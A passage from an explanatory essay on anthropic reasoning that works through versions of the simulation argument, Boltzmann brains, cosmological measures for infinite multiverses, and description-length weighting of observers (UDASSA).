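N_sim = 10 + 50 + 250 = 310

Kipping gives the two hypotheses equal priors. He takes the evidence to be only that you exist and think, which has a likelihood of 1 on both. The probability that you live in the original reality is then:

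P(original) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 / (N_sim + 1)

In the example, the probability that you are in the original reality is 50.2%. It approaches one half as the number of simulations grows but never falls below it, so Kipping concludes that you are slightly more likely to be in the original reality than in a simulation.

The limit of one half is the prior. If you gave the simulation hypothesis a prior of 90%, your credence in being simulated would approach 90%, and if you gave each of Bostrom's alternatives a third, it would approach a third. Kipping acknowledges that the prior is disputable and suggests that one half may be too high for such a complicated hypothesis. His calculation doesn't contradict Bostrom, who also says that your credence in being simulated should roughly match your credence in the third alternative.

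The result also depends on giving no extra weight to the hypothesis with more people. In the toy comparison, this is the SSA row of the table. Kipping argues that his result would survive if we counted people instead of realities, which is true as long as they only determine shares within each hypothesis. SIA also weights the hypotheses themselves. If all the realities have equal populations, it gives:

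P(original) = 2 / (N_sim + 2)

With 310 simulated realities, that is 0.6%.

Kipping also takes into account that we have not created any conscious simulations. He reasons that if the simulation hypothesis is true, the original civilisation must have created some, so we cannot be the original. The probability of living in the original reality then becomes 1/(2 − 1/λ), or 52.6% when λ is 10. But he treats not having created simulations yet as never creating them. A civilisation whose descendants will run the first simulations has the same evidence as we do now.

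Carroll's blog post *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016) describes a puzzle about this hierarchy. In the example, 250 of the 311 realities are on the lowest level, where nobody can simulate conscious people. If we are typical, we probably live there, so such simulations are impossible in our world, even though the argument began by supposing they were possible. Kipping answers that people on the lowest level could still build impressive simulations without conscious inhabitants, and might reasonably extrapolate from them. This would explain their belief in the premise without justifying it.

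### Evidence that a simulated person could not trust

Carroll's puzzle is one case of a general difficulty. Bostrom's figures for computing power come from physics, and if you are simulated, the physics you know is the physics of the simulation. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, turns this into a contradiction between three claims:

- You have good scientific evidence about the physical limits of computing.
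- You have no evidence that bears on whether you are simulated, so you can't appeal to the fact that you have two real hands.
- You know at least as much about your own body as about the limits of computing.

Bostrom needs good evidence about computing to support his three alternatives. But his indifference principle applies only if nothing you know separates you from simulated people, so he must also deny that you have evidence about your own hands. He is left holding that you know more about hypothetical computers than about your own body, which Birch calls "selective scepticism".

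One response is to give up the evidence about computing and say only that either you are simulated or one of the three alternatives is true. Birch replies by changing the DNA example. Suppose you hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, but you also know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If you have no reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to believe the figure. If you do have such a reason, you know something about your own case and shouldn't simply adopt 60%.

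Another response is that a simulated computer can be no more powerful than the real one that runs it, so the computers around us set a minimum for computing power in the world outside. Birch replies that the simulators need only give one observer the impression of seeing a powerful computer, without building a virtual one. A simulated person could safely infer at most that some civilisation was able to run at least one simulation.

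Birch accepts that this selective scepticism can be reasonable in a case like Dr. Evil's, where exact duplicates share the same true beliefs about the world and can doubt only who they are. But ancestor simulations would be very unlikely to reproduce anyone's experiences exactly. If simulated experiences can differ from the originals, the simulators may have changed anything, including the apparent laws of physics.

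A supporter of Bostrom could point out that an ancestor simulation, by definition, imitates its makers' past. If most simulated people live in faithful simulations, most of them have roughly correct beliefs about physics. This makes Bostrom's picture consistent, but it doesn't give anyone inside it a reason to believe it, because a person in an unfaithful simulation could make the same argument. This problem resembles cognitive instability but is milder, because simulated people may be right about their daily lives even if they know nothing about the computers that produce them.

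### Two arguments that avoid the problem

Carlsmith agrees that such objections are a problem for arguments that begin with evidence about computing, and offers a version that doesn't rely on that evidence. In his example, God creates nine simulated people and one who is not simulated, each in a white room with a sign explaining the arrangement. He draws a different number from one to ten for each person and writes it on their hand. You see a 3. Nobody else has your exact evidence, yet your credence in being simulated should plainly be 90%, since you are equally likely to see a 3 whether or not you are simulated.

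This shows that the group among whom you divide your credence need not consist of exact duplicates. Carlsmith requires three things of the group:

- Your evidence shows that you belong to it.
- If you knew only that you belonged to it, and what share of it was simulated, your credence in being simulated would equal that share.
- The rest of your evidence makes no difference to that credence.

For any such group, if there are *r* simulated members for every ordinary one, then:

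P(you are ordinary and the ratio is *r* to 1) = P(the ratio is *r* to 1) / (*r* + 1)

If you give credence 0.2 to there being 999,999 simulated observers like you for every ordinary one, you can have a credence of at most one in five million that this is the ratio and you are ordinary. You can believe that simulations are rare, or that you are probably simulated. But many people who expect a spectacular technological future assume that our descendants will run vast numbers of simulations of people like us and that we are nevertheless the originals, which these rules don't allow.

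The formula holds whether or not Bostrom's estimates are right, so Birch's objection to trusting them doesn't affect it. Birch's point about hands could still matter, because someone may say their hands are evidence that they are ordinary, and the last condition would then fail. Carlsmith answers that a simulated person's belief "I have hands" may well be true, because simulated hands make it true. To know that your hands are *not* simulated, you would need evidence beyond how they look and feel.

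Carlsmith's constraint doesn't settle how much credence to give a world full of simulations. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that you are much more likely to be simulated than not, even if you think such worlds are improbable. He starts by supposing that you are *not* simulated. On that supposition, your ordinary evidence about computers and human behaviour is reliable, so he avoids Birch's objection. He then asks how many simulated people you should expect for each ordinary one.

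Suppose the evidence says that there is a 90% chance that nobody will simulate people like you, and a 10% chance that there will be 100 simulated people for every ordinary one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that the odds that you are simulated must be at least as high as this expected ratio. In the example, the possibilities have these relative weights:

| Possibility | Relative weight |
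|---|---|
| No simulations, and you are ordinary | 9 |
| Many simulations, and you are ordinary | 1 |
| Many simulations, and you are simulated | 100 |

The first two weights come from the 90% and 10%, and the last comes from indifference. The probability that you are simulated is 100/110, or 91%. Your credence that there are many simulations is now 92%, compared with 10% on the supposition that you are ordinary.

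The result depends on what the 10% represents. If it is instead your credence in many simulations before you assume anything about yourself, and you then apply SSA, your credence in being simulated is 0.1 × 100/101, or 9.9%. If you later learned that you were ordinary, your credence in many simulations would fall from 10% to about 0.1%, because ordinary people are so rare in that world. Under SIA, both starting points give a 91% credence in being simulated.

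SIA therefore automatically supports Thomas's premise, while SSA would reject it. The premise is still plausible. Someone who knows that they live in the original world, and who sees a 10% chance that their descendants will run simulations, has no obvious reason to lower this to 0.1% just because those descendants would create many people. SSA has a similarly odd result when it implies that the only person in existence should be almost certain that God's fair coin will not lead to a million more. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that we need not accept Thomas's conclusion. He takes the argument as a warning that you may not be able to keep your common-sense credences about the future, even if you suppose that you are ordinary.

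Thomas finds a different objection the most interesting. You seem to know that the universe is billions of years old and mostly lifeless. Simulating all of such a universe would be wasteful when the simulators could just make it look that way. If you compare yourself only with people in truly vast universes, few of them may be simulated. If you compare yourself with everyone whose universe looks vast, then your knowledge of its real size is further evidence that you are not simulated. Thomas suggests that your evidence may consist only of how things appear, or that you can't know the size of the universe when such appearances are usually misleading. He doesn't claim that either answer is conclusive.

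He also challenges a common view, which Kipping shares, that we would have strong new evidence of being simulated if we began running simulations ourselves. Suppose that an original world creates 100 simulated worlds and each of those creates 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. Finding simulations in your own world is therefore much less likely if you are simulated than if you are not. But the discovery also rules out the hypothesis that nobody ever runs any. The two effects can be combined, starting from equal priors for this hierarchy and for a world without simulations:

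| Rule | Credence in being simulated before the discovery | Credence after it |
|---|---|---|
| Kipping's rule | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 99.98% | 99% |

The discovery raises your credence that you are simulated only if you began with serious doubts that simulations existed. If you already thought there were many, you should become slightly less confident that you are in one. Both calculations end at 100/101, because only 101 of the worlds contain simulations and one of those worlds is the original.

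### Can you accept one argument and reject the other?

In *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013), the philosopher Lyle Crawford uses the structure of the simulation argument to construct an argument that you are a "freak observer" formed by a quantum or thermal fluctuation. You can't be almost certain of both conclusions. Crawford uses this conflict against the simulation argument, then rejects the reasoning behind both arguments. In his view, evidence that simulated people or freak observers exist is no reason to think that you are one of them.

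Someone who follows Crawford, or who agrees with *Against Self-Location* that reason does not fix such credences, can dismiss both conclusions. But this view is harder to accept in ordinary cases. In Carlsmith's white rooms, the fact that nine of the ten people are simulated does seem to be a reason to think that you are simulated. Crawford needs to explain why the same reasoning fails when the simulated people are elsewhere in the universe.

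People who accept indifference can still treat Boltzmann brains and simulations differently. SSA with a wide reference class gives them the clearest reason, since it reduces the probability of Theory B to two in a million and leaves Theory S at one half. Saad's tracking theory of consciousness may give another, since a simulated person's brain states, unlike a lone Boltzmann brain's, would track the objects around them. Carroll firmly rejects universes full of Boltzmann brains but is agnostic about simulations, which is also defensible. A simulated person can have accurate memories of a simulated past, so you can believe you are one without discarding everything you remember, although you would have to discard the evidence about computing if that was your reason for believing it.

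Other ways of rejecting only one conclusion are harder to justify. If you assign a very low prior to being a Boltzmann brain because you trust your ordinary view of yourself, the same trust should keep you from thinking you are simulated. If you accept Thomas's argument, you should ask what ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary people to expect, supposing you are ordinary. Thomas says a similar argument could show that we are more likely to be Boltzmann brains, but he sets that case aside.

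Carroll's upper limit for ordinary observers allowed for enormous simulated populations, but in his long-lived universe even the tiny fraction of Boltzmann brains with your memories would vastly outnumber those simulated observers. If you give that universe any appreciable credence and divide your credence equally among everyone with your evidence, you are far more likely to be a Boltzmann brain than to be simulated. Under SSA, you can dismiss that universe and keep the simulation argument, but SIA favours that universe even more strongly than it favours Theory S.

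## How can observers be counted when there are infinitely many?

Carroll's long-lived universe contains about e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains, which is a finite number. Other cosmological theories predict a universe that never ends, with infinitely many brains and infinitely many ordinary observers. The rules described so far divide one number of observers by another, which gives no definite value when both numbers are infinite.

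### The same observers in a different order

Suppose an eternal universe contains an endless supply of ordinary people with your evidence, O1, O2, O3 and so on, and an endless supply of brains that share it, B1, B2, B3 and so on. You could list everybody and see what the share of brains tends towards as you read down the list:

| Order of the list | Share of brains |
|---|---|
| O1, B1, O2, B2, O3, B3, … | 50% |
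| One person, nine brains, one person, nine brains, … | 90% |
| One brain, nine people, one brain, nine people, … | 10% |

All three lists describe the same universe because each includes every observer exactly once. You can get any share by choosing a suitable order.

Dorr and Arntzenius state Proportion only for finite worlds, so it gives no answer for infinite ones. Indifference among duplicates would give you zero credence in being any particular one of infinitely many duplicates, and those credences can't add up to 1. Under SIA, a theory with infinitely many observers beats every theory with finitely many, however strong the evidence against the infinite theory. If two theories both have infinitely many observers, the ratio between them is infinity to infinity, which favors neither.

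Yet some infinite cases seem to have an obvious answer. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine an endless plain of black and white houses in a chessboard pattern, with one person locked in each. Your credence that your house is black should surely be 1/2. They reject the principle that the order of counting never matters, which would require your credence that you live in a black house to equal your credence that the next person on any list does. If every third house on a list is black, the principle gives equal credence to "I am in a black house", "the next person is" and "the person after that is". Exactly one of these is true, so each gets 1/3. A list with a black house in every fourth place would give 1/4. You could satisfy both requirements only by being certain in advance that the universe is finite.

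They defend the natural answer by drawing a circle around any point on the plain and finding the share of houses inside it that are black as the circle grows. This share tends to 1/2 wherever the circle is centred. Listing the houses in an order that gives a different answer requires jumping back and forth across ever larger distances. They argue that if simpler theories deserve more credence, simpler ways of counting can too.

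### Cutting off an endless universe

Counting observers within growing circles or spheres doesn't work in the infinite universes that cosmologists take most seriously. Inflation is a period of extremely rapid expansion that came before the hot Big Bang, according to a very successful theory. In many models, it always continues somewhere. The high-energy vacuum that drives it decays here and there, leaving a "pocket universe" like ours each time, but the space between the pockets grows faster than the pockets fill it. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) compares the pockets to bubbles in boiling water. String theory may allow around 10^500 kinds of vacuum, so the constants of nature could differ from pocket to pocket. Infinitely many pockets would contain life, and each would typically contain infinitely many observers.

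In relativity, the closest thing to a sphere in spacetime is a region with infinite volume, which can contain infinitely many observers. Cosmologists use a cutoff instead:

1. Choose a finite patch of inflating space.
2. Fill it with imaginary clocks that drift freely into the future as space expands.
3. Count the observations of each kind that are made before the clocks read *t*.
4. Take the ratio of the counts, and see what it tends to as *t* grows without limit.

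For two kinds of observation, the result is:

P(O₁) / P(O₂) = limit of N₁(t) / N₂(t)

The choice of starting patch usually makes no difference, but the choice of clock matters a great deal. On the chessboard, the houses near the edge of a large circle are a negligible fraction of those inside it, but in exponentially growing space most of the volume is near the edge. If the volume grows as e^(3t), about 95% of the events you count happen during the last unit of *t*, however late you stop. The ratio therefore depends on which events the clock places just before the cutoff.

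### Clocks that favour the young

The simplest cutoff uses ordinary clocks, which measure proper time. Raphael Bousso, Ben Freivogel and I-Sheng Yang worked out what it predicts in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*. The fastest-growing vacuum could multiply its volume about twentyfold every 10^−43 seconds, and the number of new pockets grows at the same rate. At any cutoff, pockets that are 13 billion years old outnumber those that have reached 13.7 billion years by a factor of about e^(10^60), because the vacuum had 700 million more years to grow before the younger ones formed. Even a one-minute difference in age would produce an overwhelming majority of younger observers.

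This is the youngness paradox, and it means that a very improbable observer who appears early can be more common than a normal one who appears late. Suppose the number of pockets grows tenfold every year, and one observer evolves in each pocket after ten years. In one pocket in a million, chance also produces an observer after a single year. Pockets at least one year old outnumber those at least ten years old by a billion to one, so the chance observers are a thousand times as common as the evolved ones.

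With realistic growth rates, the typical observer is a "Boltzmann baby", a fluctuation in the hot, dense early universe. The measure therefore predicts a background temperature well above the 2.7 kelvin we observe. Bousso and colleagues tried several modifications, including one based on a proposal by the cosmologist Andrei Linde, but none removed the conflict. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that even if you take all your evidence as given, including your memories of a cool universe, the measure makes it very probable that your surroundings are about to become extremely hot.

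### Clocks that measure expansion

The scale-factor cutoff uses a clock that measures how much the space around it has expanded:

t = ln(*a*)

Here *a* is the expansion factor since the start. A region that expands quickly reaches the cutoff sooner in ordinary time, so fast-growing vacua lose their advantage. Space has expanded by about 5% in the last 700 million years, so with this cutoff, pockets that have reached 13 billion years outnumber those that have reached 13.7 billion by only about 16%.

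Andrea De Simone, Alan Guth, Andrei Linde, Mahdiyar Noorbala, Michael Salem and Alexander Vilenkin calculated the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers for this cutoff in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*. Their main result follows from a simple balance. In a kind of vacuum that fills a share *s* of all space, brains form at a rate *b* and the vacuum decays at a rate κ (kappa), both per horizon-sized region and per expansion time.

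- Brains form for as long as the vacuum lasts, so their number is proportional to *b* × *s*.
- Ordinary observers live only soon after a pocket forms, so their number is proportional to the rate at which new pockets add volume.
- In the long run, the share *s* settles down. New pockets must then add volume as fast as decay removes it, which is κ × *s*.

The share cancels out:

brains / ordinary observers ≈ (*b* × *s*) / (κ × *s*) = *b* / κ

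This leaves out factors such as how many people live in each pocket, but even a factor of 10^(100 million) would make no difference, because all the estimates of *b* and κ have exponents of at least 10^16. The ratio is finite, and ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains if the vacuum decays faster than it makes brains.

That condition is far weaker than Page's, which required decay to outpace the expansion of space. In the multiverse, new pockets with ordinary observers keep forming as space grows, so the number of ordinary observers grows along with the number of Boltzmann brains.

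De Simone and colleagues estimate from string theory that our vacuum decays at a rate of at least e^(−10^60), on standard assumptions about particle physics. Carroll's one-gram brains form at about e^(−10^66), so they would be negligible, as would any brain heavier than about a microgram. Page's brief brains, at e^(−10^42), would still outnumber ordinary observers if the decay rate were near the bottom of the allowed range.

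### Which vacua have to decay

Every vacuum that can host Boltzmann brains, not only our own, must decay faster than it makes them. A single exception among the 10^500 vacua could produce enough brains to outnumber all ordinary observers everywhere. De Simone and colleagues therefore looked for the easiest conditions under which a brain could form. They allowed different laws of physics and treated any device that can run the same computation as a human brain as a brain. They estimated that such a device needs about 10^16 bits, though some of them doubted it would be conscious. Studies of one string-theory construction suggest that its vacua all decay at a rate of at least e^(−10^22).

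| Type of brain | Fastest estimated formation rate | Is decay at e^(−10^22) fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Built like a human brain | e^(−10^51) | yes |
| A computer made from a gas of massless particles | e^(−10^21) | no, but only just |
| A computer at the physical limit of information storage | e^(−10^16) | no |

The last two are upper limits on the rate, and perhaps nothing could reach them. A gas, for example, can't hold itself together against the expansion of space.

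The longest-lived vacuum is a harder case because it fills almost all of the volume. Ordinary observers in other vacua descend from it through rare jumps to higher energy, and it must produce Boltzmann brains less often than these jumps occur. De Simone and colleagues think it probably meets this condition only if it produces no brains. It plausibly produces none, since it probably has very low energy and particle physics too simple to build complex structures.

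A stable vacuum with zero energy would be worse because it never decays, so κ is zero. String theory implies that at least one such vacuum exists, with ten dimensions. If brains could form there at any nonzero rate, they would outnumber ordinary observers under the scale-factor cutoff. De Simone and colleagues set this possibility aside, hoping that fluctuations in such a vacuum do not count as real events. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argue for a similar conclusion about the de Sitter vacuum.

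### A test, or an answer chosen in advance?

Cosmologists have proposed many other measures. These four show how much the predictions differ:

| Measure | What it counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proper time | Everything before ordinary clocks reach a set time | Nearly all observers live far too early |
| Pocket-based | A sample from each kind of vacuum, weighted by how common that kind is | Brains dominate in at least some versions |
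| Scale factor | Everything before space has expanded by a set amount | Brains dominate if some vacuum decays too slowly |
| Causal diamond | Everything that could both receive signals from a single path through spacetime and send signals back to it | The results depend on where the path starts |

De Simone and colleagues say that measures, or methods of counting, under which Boltzmann brains greatly outnumber normal observers "should be ruled out". If brains dominated, your next experience would almost certainly be incoherent, and it never is. The argument therefore rests on a failed prediction, not on deciding in advance that we aren't Boltzmann brains. Bousso and colleagues similarly argue for treating a measure like any other theory. It should be simple, general, well defined and consistent with observation, and we can eliminate the candidates that fail. The proper-time cutoff, for example,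 failed because it predicted the wrong temperature for the sky.

Passing the brain test is weaker evidence for a measure than it may seem, because the prediction depends on the measure, the rate at which vacua decay and the rate at which brains form, all of which are uncertain. De Simone and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for different conclusions. They say that if we trust the scale-factor cutoff, we can infer from the absence of brains that every vacuum decays quickly, but if we find no good reason to believe that, we should look at other measures. Either way, no result about brains refutes all three assumptions at once. A measure can also be modified just to remove the brains. The pocket-based measure originally predicted that we should be brains, and Bousso and colleagues complain that its refinement "seems ad hoc".

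Independent predictions are better evidence. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg calculated that galaxies could not form if the vacuum energy were much larger than a certain value. If our pocket is typical of those that contain galaxies, its vacuum energy should be not far below that limit, and in 1998 astronomers found that it is. Neither the scale-factor cutoff nor the causal diamond was designed to produce the measured value. The scale-factor cutoff predicts a range that includes it and excludes values more than about ten times larger or smaller, and Bousso and colleagues report even better agreement for the causal diamond.

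Collisions between our pocket and others might have offered another test. Predicting their pattern across the sky requires choosing a measure and a starting surface. Salem (2011), in *Bubble collisions and measures of the multiverse*, found that the starting surface would leave a visible mark only if our parent vacuum had not much more energy than our own pocket had during inflation, and in that case we would probably see few collisions anyway.

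Every cutoff also falls in the middle of some observers' lives, and moving it outwards only replaces those observers with others. For someone who lives another five billion years, most cutoffs give the end of that period only about half as much weight as the beginning. Some physicists have concluded that time might end, with a 50% chance of its ending within a few billion years. Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin reply that later stages of life contribute less to the average, and nothing physical has to stop. On either reading, this odd result comes from using the cutoff to define probabilities, and none of our observations requires us to accept it.

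### Measures as part of a reasonable prior

On the usual view, one measure is correct and physicists have to discover which. The cosmologist Max Tegmark has written of a measure "that nature subscribes to". Dorr and Arntzenius find such facts obscure and see no need for them. They treat a measure as a way of dividing your credence among the observers in a given world. When several simple measures are available, a reasonable person averages them:

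P(you are F | T) = *w*₁ × μ₁(F) + *w*₂ × μ₂(F) + …

Here μ₁(F) is the share of observers with property F under the first measure. The weights *w* add up to 1, and simpler measures generally get more weight. For example, an endless road might have a wall across it, with houses 100 metres apart to the west and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Counting people within ever larger circles puts 100/101 of them in the west. Extending the count by equal numbers of houses in each direction instead puts half of them there. With equal weights, your credence in living in the west would be the average of the two shares, about 75%.

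Bad measures then lose almost all their credence when you update on your evidence. Suppose an infinite universe has the same mix of observers as Theory B, and two equally simple measures apply to it. One gives your orderly evidence a likelihood of two in a million, because it counts the disordered brains in full. The other gives it a likelihood of 1, because it mostly counts observers who live soon after a Big Bang. The average likelihood is about 1/2, so if you began with equal credence in this universe and Theory A, your credence in this universe falls to about 1/3. Your credence about your own position now follows the second measure almost completely. The arithmetic is the same as for Srednicki and Hartle's xerographic distributions, but here simplicity limits which distributions can count.

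Dorr and Arntzenius deny that the measure problem is a reason to reject infinite universes. Tegmark thinks it shows that we should give up the idea of infinite space and time, and Paul Steinhardt, a critic of inflation, argues that a theory that needs an added measure makes no firm predictions of its own. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that the problem would count against a theory only if *every* reasonably simple measure made our evidence vanishingly improbable, which nobody has shown for eternal inflation.

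Dorr and Arntzenius's answer is in tension with their treatment of finite worlds. There, Proportion gives Theory B a likelihood of two in a million and doesn't allow averaging over measures that would give it a higher one. In an infinite universe with the same mix of observers, averaging can reduce the theory's likelihood by only a factor of two. It is hard to see why adding infinitely many copies of the same population should make orderly experience so much less surprising. Dorr and Arntzenius recognize that averaging might make Proportion look "ugly and ad hoc". They hope that a good account of who counts as an observer will exclude every measure that disagrees with Proportion in finite worlds, but they leave this for later work.

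### SIA with infinite populations

Averaging over measures doesn't solve the problem for SIA, because a measure gives the share of observers within one universe who have your evidence, whereas SIA requires a number that can be compared between universes. In *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, an unpublished essay defending SIA, Gunter (2019) suggests using the density of observers instead of their total. Suppose Theories A and B each describe an endless row of equal regions, and every region has the population that the theory had in the toy comparison. Both totals are infinite, but the density of people with your evidence is 1,000 per region under A and 2,000 under B. Using these densities, SIA would again give B a credence of 2/3.

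SIA now gives equal weight to two universes with the same density of observers, even if one is a trillion times larger. The presumptuous philosopher can therefore still favour a theory for predicting a higher density of observers, but not for predicting a larger universe. This is close to Neal's conclusion, which supported SIA only for theories that disagree about observer density.

Density brings its own problems:

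- It may have no limit. Gunter describes alternating full and empty rings, each with as much area as everything inside it. As you move outwards, the density swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever.
- It needs a common unit of volume. If everything in one universe were half the size of its counterpart in another, the density would be eight times higher, though nobody inside would notice. Gunter proposes measuring volume by how much information a region can hold, but in continuous space even the position of one particle could take infinitely many digits to record.
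- It matters whether you divide by space or by spacetime. Per unit of space, Carroll's long-lived universe has an immense number of brains over its lifetime. Per unit of spacetime it is almost empty.

In an eternally inflating universe you would also need a cutoff before you could calculate the density, and different cutoffs would give different answers.

Gunter also suggests accepting that SIA multiplies by infinity and compensating in the prior. Surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, make it possible to give each infinite universe an infinitely small prior. Multiplying that prior by the infinite population can then produce an ordinary credence, so SIA no longer makes you certain that the universe is infinite. Gunter finds this prior by choosing the final credences and working backwards. This proves that someone can accept SIA without being certain that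 the universe is infinite, but it gives no independent reason to think the universe is finite or infinite.

### The position in 2026

De Simone and colleagues concluded that their result did not rule out the scale-factor cutoff but that "the situation remains uncertain". In June 2026, Janssen still described the measure problem as unsolved and the multiverse as a hypothesis without experimental confirmation. Bousso and colleagues expected that a fundamental theory would eventually determine one measure, but no such theory exists yet.

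Another approach is to find a universe that doesn't need a cutoff. In the repeating universe that Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani proposed in 2026, every cycle is the same, so you could count the brains and ordinary observers in one finite cycle and use that ratio for the whole. This would settle how to divide credence within such a universe, but it would not help SIA compare that universe with others, because a universe that repeats forever still contains infinitely many observers.

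## Can observers be weighted by description length instead of counted?

Averaging over simple measures, as Dorr and Arntzenius suggest, requires some standard of simplicity. One standard from computer science is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given output. Several theorists use it to weight observers directly, giving a lot of weight to an observer whom a short program can pick out. Nobody then has to count observers or choose a cutoff.

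### The universal prior

Suppose you write a program for a general-purpose computer by tossing a fair coin for each bit. You will hit on any particular program of 100 bits with probability 2^−100. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, gives each string of bits *x* the probability that a program written this way prints it:

m(x) = sum of 2^−(length of p), over all programs p that print x

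Each program must mark its own end, because otherwise the probabilities could add up to more than 1. The shortest program contributes much of the sum, so m(x) is roughly 2^−K(x), where K(x) is that program's length in bits. A string of a thousand zeros has a very short program, which needs only an instruction to repeat a zero and about ten bits for the number 1,000. A record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The blog Putanumonit (2023) applies this to experiences. Each extra bit halves the probability, so an experience that needs 20 more bits than another is about a million times less likely.

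A second version of the universal prior can be used for prediction. Here the program may print bits forever, and a string's probability is the chance that the output begins with that string. The probability of the next bits, given the bits so far, is the probability of the whole string divided by the probability of the bits so far. If a computer could simulate the process that produces the bits, these predictions almost certainly converge on the true probabilities. After *n* ones in a row, for instance, the probability of a zero is around 1/*n* for most values of *n*. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will ever print anything, so anyone who applies it to the universe has to use estimates.

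### Adding the location to the laws

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, used description length to compare theories of the whole universe. He started with an obviously useless theory, the string made by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). A tiny program can generate this string, which contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. But you can't predict anything from it unless you know where in the string you are, and stating the place takes about as many bits as the record itself. Hutter notes that an endless random string has the same defect, and compares it to a Boltzmann brain.

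His remedy is to charge a theory for both things:

length of a complete theory = bits for the laws and starting conditions + bits to locate the observer

He estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed in the visible universe, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 more pick out one person from seven billion, for a total of 111. A program for the known laws of physics might take 20,000 characters, or 160,000 bits, and perhaps a tenth of that in its shortest form. Locating an ordinary person in a huge universe therefore adds very little to the length of a theory, whereas locating one in a string of all possible numbers adds an enormous amount.

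Hutter uses the sum to choose one best theory. Wei Dai had already proposed using it as an observer measure on the everything-list, an online discussion group, according to a wiki page titled *UDASSA*. The name stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Hal Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, set out the idea for the same group. You treat your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments in all possible worlds, with weights that come from the universal prior:

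weight of observer-moment *i* in world T ≈ 2^−(bits for the laws of T + bits to locate *i* in T)

The weight falls by half for each extra bit. *Summary of UDASSA*, a fuller version of Finney's account, splits the description into these two parts because printing an observer's mental state directly, without generating a world, would usually take far more bits. On Neal's estimate that a human brain stores about 10^11 bits, a program that did this could be around a million times longer than Hutter's program for physics. The rule therefore does not lead to solipsism, at least for minds like ours. Tomasik points out that a mind as simple as the string 11010 would be easier to write down than to find in a universe.

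The weights are "absolute" because they don't depend on which observer-moment you are in now. UDASSA doesn't divide them by the number of observers in each world, as SSA does. Disordered brains count against Theory B under SSA because of that division. With UDASSA, adding those brains to the far future doesn't lengthen your own address.

### Why the number of brains stops mattering

A rough estimate shows how this works for Boltzmann brains. The history of the observable universe can be divided into about 10^245 cells, each one Planck length wide and one Planck time long, the smallest units that current physics gives any meaning to. An address for any one cell takes about 800 bits. Leaving aside the laws, which are the same for everyone in a given world, an ordinary observer therefore has a weight of at least about 2^−800, or 10^−241.

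Now suppose the future contains N cells, and a fraction *d* of them hold a Boltzmann brain. On Carroll's estimate, *d* is about e^(−10^66). An address for one of N cells takes log₂N bits, so each brain has a weight of 1/N. Their total weight is:

(number of brains) × (weight of each) = (d × N) × (1/N) = d

The total weight of the brains doesn't depend on how long the future lasts, because a longer future contains more brains but makes each one proportionally harder to locate. This is true even if the future is endless, since the weights of all possible addresses add up to at most 1, and brains scattered evenly among those addresses get a share of about *d*. In Carroll's long-lived universe, Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary people by about e^(10^122) to one, but a single ordinary person still has vastly more weight than all the brains together.

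The estimate leaves out the chance events that led to your particular memories, which the program must also specify if the laws of physics involve chance. Hutter lists this information as part of a complete theory but sets it aside in his comparison. Even if it took all 10^11 bits of Neal's estimate, the result would hold, because e^(−10^66) corresponds to more than 10^66 bits.

In Finney's summary, every extra copy of an observer still adds weight, even an exact copy. Twice as many copies in the same volume have twice the weight, but twice as many copies in twice the volume have the same weight as before. As in Gunter's version of SIA, density matters, so the presumptuous philosopher has no reason to prefer a universe just because it is bigger. The rule also makes the choice between Theory A and a version of Theory B whose brains form in the far future depend almost entirely on the length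 of their laws.

### The choice of pointer and of computer

The cancellation depends on how the program specifies a location. This table applies three methods to Carroll's long-lived universe. The figures are again estimates, and they leave out any description length that is the same for both groups.

| How the program states a location | Weight of ordinary observers | Weight of all Boltzmann brains together |
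|---|---|---|
| The same number of bits for every cell in the universe's history | about e^(−10^122) | about e^(−10^66) |
| An address counted from the Big Bang, with fewer bits for early cells | at least 2^−800 | at most about e^(−10^66) |
| "The *k*th brain-like object", in order of time | about 97% | up to about 3% |

If all addresses have the same length, Boltzmann brains get most of the weight, as they do when every observer counts equally. An ordinary observer's address must then be long enough to cover the whole future, including times the observer never sees. The universal prior includes this method along with all the others, but it gives far more weight to the short programs that count from the Big Bang.

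The search method in the last row is based on an idea of Tomasik's. In a grid of zeros with a single 1, stating the coordinates of the 1 takes more bits as the grid grows, but a 70-character program that searches for it always takes 560 bits. Tomasik suggests that a program could find a person in a similar way, by listing the objects in the universe that contain roughly as much water as a human body and picking one by its number on the list.

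A program that lists brains doesn't have to describe the empty space between them. If about 10^11 ordinary people come first on the list, and the program uses an efficient standard code for whole numbers, everyone later on the list together gets about 3% of the weight, however many of them there are. Most of those brains have disordered experiences, and in the toy comparison only one in a million shares your evidence, so given that evidence you are still almost certainly ordinary.

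The choice of pointer has stranger effects when we compare ordinary people. Tomasik objects that the rule seems to make you more likely to be George Washington than the fourth child of an enslaved family in a remote part of South Carolina, because a president is easier to specify. A commenter he cites replies that "president" is too complicated a concept for a short program, which would use physical measurements instead. Tomasik answers that some arbitrariness would remain. If the program numbers people in a list, person 1,000,000,000 will probably have a shorter description than person 1,842,017,023, yet having a round number seems irrelevant to how likely you are to be that person.

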